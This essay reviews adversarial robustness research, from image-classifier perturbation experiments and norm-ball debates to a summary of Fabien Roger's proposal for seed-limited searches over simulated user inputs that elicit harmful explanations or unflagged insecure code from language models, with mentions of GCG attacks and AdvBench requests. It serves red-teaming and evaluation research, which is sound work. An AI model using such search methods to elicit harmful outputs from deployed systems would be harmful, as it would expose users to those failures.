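*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a LessWrong essay, also argues for studying perturbations even when no attacker is expected. If we think a network has learned to recognize birds, but its "bird" category includes many obvious non-birds, we have misunderstood what we built. The essay describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that helps explain what such networks learn. In a two-class version, one would perturb pictures of birds until a classifier classifies them as bicycles, label them "bicycle", and do the reverse with pictures of bicycles. A new network trained only on these pictures, whose labels all look wrong to people, does well on ordinary photographs.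 The perturbations must therefore contain real information about the classes that people don't notice or use.

The essay also describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained networks to resist L2 perturbations, so that they stopped relying on these patterns. They then searched for larger perturbations that would still fool the networks, up to a length of 30 (two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart). These perturbations also changed what people saw when they looked at the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of the same length had no effect. This suggests that the networks had come to use features more like ours. It also means that keeping a perturbation within this length no longer guarantees that the picture's original label is still correct.

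Pixel-level perturbations are a poor guide to what a developer should fix, however, because most of them look like noise and don't reveal which visible features mislead the classifier. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to produce visible features that fool a classifier. One patch that made ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. To test whether the circles mattered, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55 percent confidence, to fly, with 97 percent confidence.

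Another argument for the norm ball is that it sets a minimum standard. Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside it as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues expect that a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. This follows directly when the attacker uploads files, because the attacker can submit images with small perturbations. It doesn't follow for a road camera if nobody is tampering with its images, because a classifier could fail on perturbations in the norm ball and still cope well with rain.

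*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a commentary on the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that researchers like norm-ball perturbations because one short equation defines them and they require no knowledge of the application. It also repeats the critique's point that the best defences optimize the norm-ball score directly and don't seem to work against other attacks. The results on unforeseen attacks support a weaker version of that last point. The defences do help somewhat against other attacks, but a developer choosing between the two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 by their L∞ scores would pick the one that does worse against those attacks.

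Rando and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the field's slow progress. They write about language models, where researchers can't agree on what counts as a harmful answer or a permitted attack. Defending against small image perturbations is a much simpler problem, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they argue that researchers who can't solve it have little hope of solving a vaguer one. They accept work on vague problems when the danger is clear and immediate, but want researchers to state whether their goal is security or scientific understanding.

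I find both arguments compatible with a division of labour.

### Inputs that ordinary users would send

Developers of language models also need tests that reflect real use. In *Project*, a note from April 2025, Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposes a way to find inputs from benign users that would make a deployed model behave badly. He says existing searches either allow any trick that makes the model misbehave, which reveals little about natural failures, or aim for realism without defining it.

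Roger rejects two obvious definitions. An input can look realistic and still be carefully selected. For example, a record of a model's actions might contain many timestamps precise to the millisecond, and Roger "would not be shocked" if certain choices of timestamp led to evil behaviour "(as observed in image adversarial robustness)". The note makes no other comparison with images.

A realistic input also can't be defined as a likely one, because real inputs contain such timestamps too, and any particular combination of them is extremely improbable. Even short prompts are individually improbable. Roger showed a language model a few examples from AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, and the model gave another request from the collection a probability of around 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. If such a request causes bad behaviour, we can't tell from its probability alone whether anything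 similar would happen in a million uses.

Roger's solution is to limit how much choice the searcher has:

1. Train a model, SIM, to imitate the inputs that benign users send.
2. Generate inputs from numbered seeds. A seed fixes all of SIM's random choices, so each seed gives one input.
3. Allow only as many seeds as the number of inputs expected in deployment.

If the model will receive a million inputs, the searcher may use seeds 1 to 1,000,000. These inputs are like a random sample of what users will send, so the search is likely to find bad behaviour if and only if that behaviour is likely to occur in deployment. This assumes that SIM imitates users perfectly, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic but probably fine.

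Trying every seed would take too long, so Roger proposes using one seed from 1 to 1,000 for the first half of the input and another for the second half, which still allows a million combinations. A searcher can generate all 1,000 first halves, choose the most promising, and try 1,000 endings for it. This takes 2,000 pieces of text instead of a million full inputs. In the general version, the searcher can switch seeds at any point, and a longer list of seeds and switching points counts as more cherry-picking. Roger sketches a way to turn such a list into a single number but doesn't think the exact formula matters.

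Roger suggests a competition to find the least cherry-picked inputs that make a model produce, for example, a harmful explanation or code with a security flaw it doesn't point out. Roger expects people to beat language models at finding such inputs, and suspects that training on them would generalize much better than training on GCG, an automated attack whose inputs don't look realistic. The note reports no experiments.

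It doesn't propose the method for image classifiers either. Diffusion models also generate pictures from seeds, so a similar limit could work for a search over scenes. But someone would first have to train a generator on a representative sample of the pictures that the classifier receives in use.
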